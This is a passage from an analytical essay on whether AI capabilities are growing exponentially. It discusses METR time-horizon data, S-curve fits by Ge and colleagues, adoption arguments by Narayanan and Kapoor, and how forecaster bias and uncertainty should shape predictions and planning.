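AI progress also lacks a natural unit like the number of infected people. The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares METR's time horizons, which curve upwards, with Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks and rises in a nearly straight line. It argues that the two graphs show essentially the same progress on different vertical axes. If the horizon doubles whenever the index gains a fixed number of points, that progress can look steady or explosive depending on which measure is plotted.

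Even on METR's own scale, equal multiples are not equally difficult to achieve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If anything, this helps Schrittwieser's case, because the recent doublings were the hard ones.

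The choice of tasks matters too. When METR revised its task suite in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), even though the AI systems themselves had not changed. Over two years, the old estimate implies 21-fold growth and the new one 48-fold.

### The S-curve dispute

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, attacked the premise that the trend will continue. They took METR's horizons for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025, and fitted an S-curve of the form

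$$h(t) = \frac{\gamma}{1 + e^{-(\delta_1 t + \delta_2)}}$$

where *h* is the horizon at time *t* and γ is the ceiling. Such a curve looks exponential at first, then reaches a turning point, after which it gains less each month. METR had tried an S-curve as well and found a turning point far in the future. Ge and colleagues found one on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared.

That date makes a strong prediction. At the turning point the exponent is zero, so the horizon is exactly half the ceiling. GPT-5 came out two months later and has a horizon of a little over 3 hours on METR's current tasks. The ceiling should therefore be no higher than 6 or 7 hours. (Ge and colleagues used METR's older tasks, on which GPT-5's horizon was shorter still.)

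Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reproduces METR's later estimates for three models in this table. The figures for Claude Mythos Preview are the ones given earlier.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
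| Claude Mythos Preview | Added May 2026 | At least 16 hours | 186 minutes |

The interval for Opus 4.6 is wide enough that it may not have exceeded the ceiling, but Mythos, with at least 16 hours, very probably did.

One reason for the bad prediction is how Ge and colleagues measured errors. They fitted the S-curve in minutes, whereas METR fits ratios. Suppose a curve gives 8 minutes for an old model whose horizon is 4, and 170 minutes for a new model whose horizon is 180. The error is larger for the new model in minutes (10 against 4), but far larger for the old model as a ratio, because the curve doubles its horizon. Fitting in minutes therefore means that the last few models determine the curve's shape, and a small dip among them can look like the start of a plateau. The S-curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge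 that this comparison isn't fair.

Their paper also contains a more interesting model, which multiplies two S-curves. One represents the basic abilities that an AI model gets from more data and greater size. The other represents "reasoning", the training that teaches an AI model to work through a problem before answering, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in 2024. They put the turning point for basic abilities in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. Until about July 2026 the forecast is nearly the same as METR's seven-month exponential, so the results of February and May don't show which is better. If anything, both forecasts were too low. METR's November update, which found continued exponential improvement on some kinds of task, is evidence against the plateau, although it is too early to say much about a slowdown that was forecast to begin in the summer.

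Ge and colleagues prove that the product of several S-curves that start at different times can look roughly exponential until the last one begins to level off. Kurzweil expected new breakthroughs to keep coming, but Ge and colleagues say there is no guarantee that they will and leave the question to experts in the field. Exponential growth bias doesn't explain this disagreement, since both sides can calculate exponential growth.

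They also called continued exponential growth plausible and said they weren't offering a rigorous forecast. The conference version has a bolder title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but its abstract repeats that disclaimer.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, replied in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (a sigmoid is an S-curve). He grants that all exponential growth ends, but objects that forecasters keep predicting the end too soon. United Nations demographers repeatedly expected falling birth rates to level off, and energy forecasters expected the same of growth in solar power, but both trends continued.

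For a trend that nobody understands, Alexander suggests assuming that it will last about as long again as it has lasted already. If it began *T* years ago, the chance that it ends within the next *t* years is

$$\frac{t}{T + t}$$

If the trend began in 2019, *T* is 7, and the chance that it ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%. But the result depends on the starting date. Someone who thinks a new, faster trend began in 2024 would set *T* to 2 and get a 50% chance that the faster growth ends within two years.

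Alexander's examples are also selected from failed predictions of a levelling-off. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe failed predictions of both levelling-off and acceleration. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to settle at about 72% of the population. In the United States it is now around 92%. Modis was right that growth had to level off, because a share can't exceed 100%, but his ceiling was too low. A century earlier, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling of coal output to predict that the pace of progress would become practically infinite by 2025.

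### Fast progress and slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a different reason for expecting gradual change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that inventing a method, turning it into a useful product and getting people to adopt it are separate stages, and that adoption is usually slow. A hospital can't let AI choose treatments just because it did well on a test. Doctors have to learn how it fails with real patients, decide who is responsible for its errors and change their routines. Similarly, factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their buildings around it.

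Narayanan and Kapoor also think that slow adoption can hold back AI's abilities. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, learn from experience on real roads, and safety concerns limit how fast they can gain that experience.

Calling this view "exponential blindness" misses the point, because Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts concern hospitals and factories rather than METR's curve.

In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project replied that people had taken up chatbots unusually fast, and that the most important adoption will happen inside AI companies. A company that uses AI for its own research doesn't have to wait for hospitals or regulators. AI might then become far more capable while most workplaces change little.

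METR's report on Anthropic gives this reply some support, since METR attributed most of a near-doubling in the pace of progress to AI. But research also takes judgement, where AI is improving less. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or slow to appear. In METR's November tests, models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor said he wasn't surprised that they fell short on open-ended tasks.

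How much this matters depends on how much of the work requires judgement. Suppose AI makes 80% of a research project ten times faster and leaves the other 20% unchanged. The project takes 0.08 + 0.2 = 0.28 of the original time, so it goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its 80% instantly, the project would go only five times faster. A critic of Narayanan and Kapoor has to argue that the remaining 20% will shrink too, which again is a question about AI and research rather than about anyone's psychology.

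### Bias towards fast forecasts

Sceptics make their own charges of bias, the most obvious being commercial interest. Schrittwieser works for a company that gains if investors expect rapid progress. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that readers should treat a company's announcement of a new model and the accompanying documents as advertising to customers and investors. Revenue is harder to exaggerate than ability, but a reply to another forum post, *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, points out that revenue growth so far would also fit an investment bubble, or useful products that don't lead to AGI.

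This charge is weaker against METR, whose chart supports much of Schrittwieser's argument. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that METR gets most of its funding from private philanthropies. AI companies let it use their models for free but give it no money. Employees of AI companies on the LEAP panel also did not forecast very differently from other experts.

Another charge is that people pay too much attention to the most striking results. The 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was twice that of GPT-5.2, and Lee thinks it did a lot to create the impression that progress was accelerating. METR's David Rein warned at the time that the measurement was "extremely noisy". Anyone who quoted only the 12-hour figure left out the 80% horizon from the same test, which rose only from 66 minutes to 70.

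When Mythos appeared in May, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a similar complaint in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He objects that succeeding half the time is a low bar, that the tasks are all in software development, and that nobody has shown that the curve will continue. These are fair objections to what people concluded from the chart, but the results at an 80% success rate no longer suggest slow progress, since Mythos raised the length of task completed at that rate from 70 minutes to more than three hours.

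Fisher and Severini describe an attachment to dramatic futures and trace current expectations of AGI to the Singularity movement, whose members believed that accelerating technology would soon transform humanity beyond recognition. Vernor Vinge, a novelist and computer scientist in the movement, said in 1983 that he was more certain that this would happen than how. Kurzweil called it our destiny. Fisher and Severini find the same confidence in Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who described technological progress as "unstoppable" in 2021. They suggest that such ideas also influenced the early expert surveys that more cautious writers relied on.

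They argue that anyone who believes AGI is coming has to defend three claims: that non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, that history is a good guide to the future, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. This is a strong objection to calling AGI inevitable, because that would require certainty about all three.

This argument is much weaker against a forecaster who gives rapid progress a 30% chance, because she can be unsure about every step. Her forecast may not depend on all three claims. Translators lose their jobs if machines translate well and cheaply, whether or not philosophers would call the machines intelligent. Her forecast also requires exponential growth to last only a few more years.

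Roy-Stang and Davies (2025), in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, list more than a dozen biases that could affect people who build, study or regulate AI. Several would lead people to forecast faster progress than is likely. Developers may underestimate how long their own projects will take, as people generally do. Researchers who have noticed an exponential trend may overlook signs of a plateau. Policymakers may stay too close to a date they heard from a respected scientist, whether that date is early or late.

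Other biases on the list work in the opposite direction. People tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of many unlikely events will happen. If ten companies each had an independent 5% chance of building AGI by some date, the chance that at least one would succeed is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

or 40%. Someone who pictures a single company might say 5%.

Roy-Stang and Davies chose these biases from existing research and suggest experiments to test whether they affect judgments about AI, but did not run any. Their examples show how a bias could distort a forecast, but they don't show that one has. The list is long enough that a critic can find a bias to explain almost any forecast she dislikes.

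### What the cause of a belief can show

Fisher and Severini quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, who said that optimists and pessimists about AI differ mostly in temperament. He said he worries because he is "mildly depressed". The investor Marc Andreessen dismissed pessimists as ideologues or opportunists. Even if both men were right about why people hold these views, those reasons would not change how safe AI is or how fast it progresses.

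The genetic fallacy is rejecting a belief just because of where it came from. An economist might expect slow AI progress because she hates the thought of fast progress. Her dislike explains her belief but doesn't settle whether it is true, so her forecast still needs to be checked.

Bias should still affect how much weight we give to someone's word. Suppose you think fast and slow progress are equally likely, and you ask an employee of an AI company which to expect. She would say "fast" 90% of the time if progress were going to be fast, and 75% of the time if it were going to be slow. Her answer of "fast" should raise your probability of fast progress to

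$$\frac{0.90}{0.90 + 0.75} \approx 0.55$$

or 55%. An independent expert who would say "fast" 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it weren't would raise it to 80%.

The employee's bias makes her answer very weak evidence for fast progress, but it doesn't make it evidence for slow progress. Your estimate goes back towards its starting point of 50%, not below it. People who prove that an opponent is biased often go further and treat their own view as confirmed. Statements against a person's own interests are stronger evidence, so if the employee had said "slow", your probability of fast progress should have dropped to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.25), or about 29%.

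Possible bias matters most when we have to rely on someone's judgement. Schrittwieser's job at Anthropic is a poor reason to reject his argument, because anyone can look at METR's data and ask whether the trend will last. It is a better reason to be cautious about Anthropic's internal evidence, which outsiders can't fully check.

A forecaster's record can also justify a correction. If her last twenty forecasts of different technologies were mostly too low by about a third, raising her next one would be sensible. A few misses on AI benchmarks in the same year would be much weaker grounds for a correction, since one surprise could have caused them all. And if a hundred people share a motive, or all got their date from the same scientist, their agreement should count for little more than one opinion.

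### An unbiased forecast can miss either way

Even a forecaster with no bias at all can look as if she has one. Imagine that she thinks time horizons will grow either 8-fold a year or 2-fold a year, and finds both equally likely. She wants to give a single number for growth over two years. Because growth multiplies, she takes the geometric mean of the two rates:

$$\sqrt{8 \times 2} = 4 \text{ per year}, \qquad 4^2 = 16 \text{ over two years}$$

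| | Growth is fast | Growth is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Growth per year | 8-fold | 2-fold |
| Doubling time | 4 months | 12 months |
| Actual growth over two years | 64-fold | 4-fold |
| Her forecast | 16-fold | 16-fold |
| Error | Too low by a factor of 4 | Too high by a factor of 4 |

If growth turns out faster than a forecaster predicted, critics will say that she couldn't grasp exponential change, and if it turns out slower, others will say that she fell for the hype. She made the same forecast from the same evidence in both cases, so we can't diagnose a bias from one miss, however large.

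Her forecast of 16-fold growth is also easy to misread as a belief in moderate growth, when she is sure that 16-fold growth won't happen. Similarly, an answer of 23% on the LEAP panel could come from experts with very different beliefs. She would do better to report both possibilities, 4-fold and 64-fold growth. Their ordinary average, 34, would have made her look bolder without changing her beliefs. It would have been too low by a factor of about 2 if growth is fast, and too high by a factor of 8.5 if it is slow.

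Her next forecast is more revealing. If horizons have grown 8-fold after one year, she knows which case she is in and should forecast 8-fold growth for the second year too. If she says 4-fold again, she is updating too slowly. Real evidence is never this clear, so a careful forecaster would move only part of the way toward 8-fold.

### Planning for the wrong speed

A planner often has to act on one number, and an error in either direction can do harm. For example, AI progress overtook METR's own test suite. By May 2026 the suite could no longer measure the best model properly, and Kinniment and colleagues didn't publish the update with longer tasks until November. For about six months, the best-known measure of AI progress was least reliable for the models that people most wanted to know about. The delay doesn't prove that METR expected slower progress, because long tasks are hard to prepare.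 Somebody has to work out how long they take skilled people.

Investment in computing shows the opposite risk. According to The Indian Express, AI companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips in the hope of keeping METR's curve rising, and investors study the chart for signs that the boom is ending. If progress slows, the data centres will still be useful for running existing models, but a company that borrowed on the assumption of 64-fold growth could be in serious trouble if growth is only 4-fold.

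People who urge preparation sometimes say that it costs little if fast progress never comes. Whether that is true depends on the preparation. As a rough rule, a measure is worth taking if

$$p \times L > C$$

where *p* is the probability of fast progress, *L* is the loss that the measure would prevent if it comes, and *C* is the cost of the measure. Suppose a city thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will soon displace many of its office workers, and that a retraining scheme would then save it $50 million. The scheme is worth up to $10 million. At $2 million, the city should go ahead even though it expects to waste the money. At $30 million, it should wait, unless it comes to think that fast progress is at least 60% likely.

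So the claim holds for measures that take few resources, such as preparing harder tests or drafting an emergency plan, because people with very different timelines can agree on them. For measures that take a lot of resources, the disagreement about timelines matters a great deal, and calling the doubters biased doesn't change whether those measures are worthwhile.

Preparing for fast AI progress can also do harm that is easy to overlook. Roy-Stang and Davies warn that unnecessary precautions could delay safe and useful technology. Fisher and Severini point out that governments and companies which believe AGI is inevitable will race to build it first, so preparing for fast progress can help bring it about. Ge and colleagues mention people choosing a degree or a career. A city can close a retraining scheme after a year, but a student who gives up medicine because she expects AI to replace doctors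 by 2030 may find it very hard to go back.
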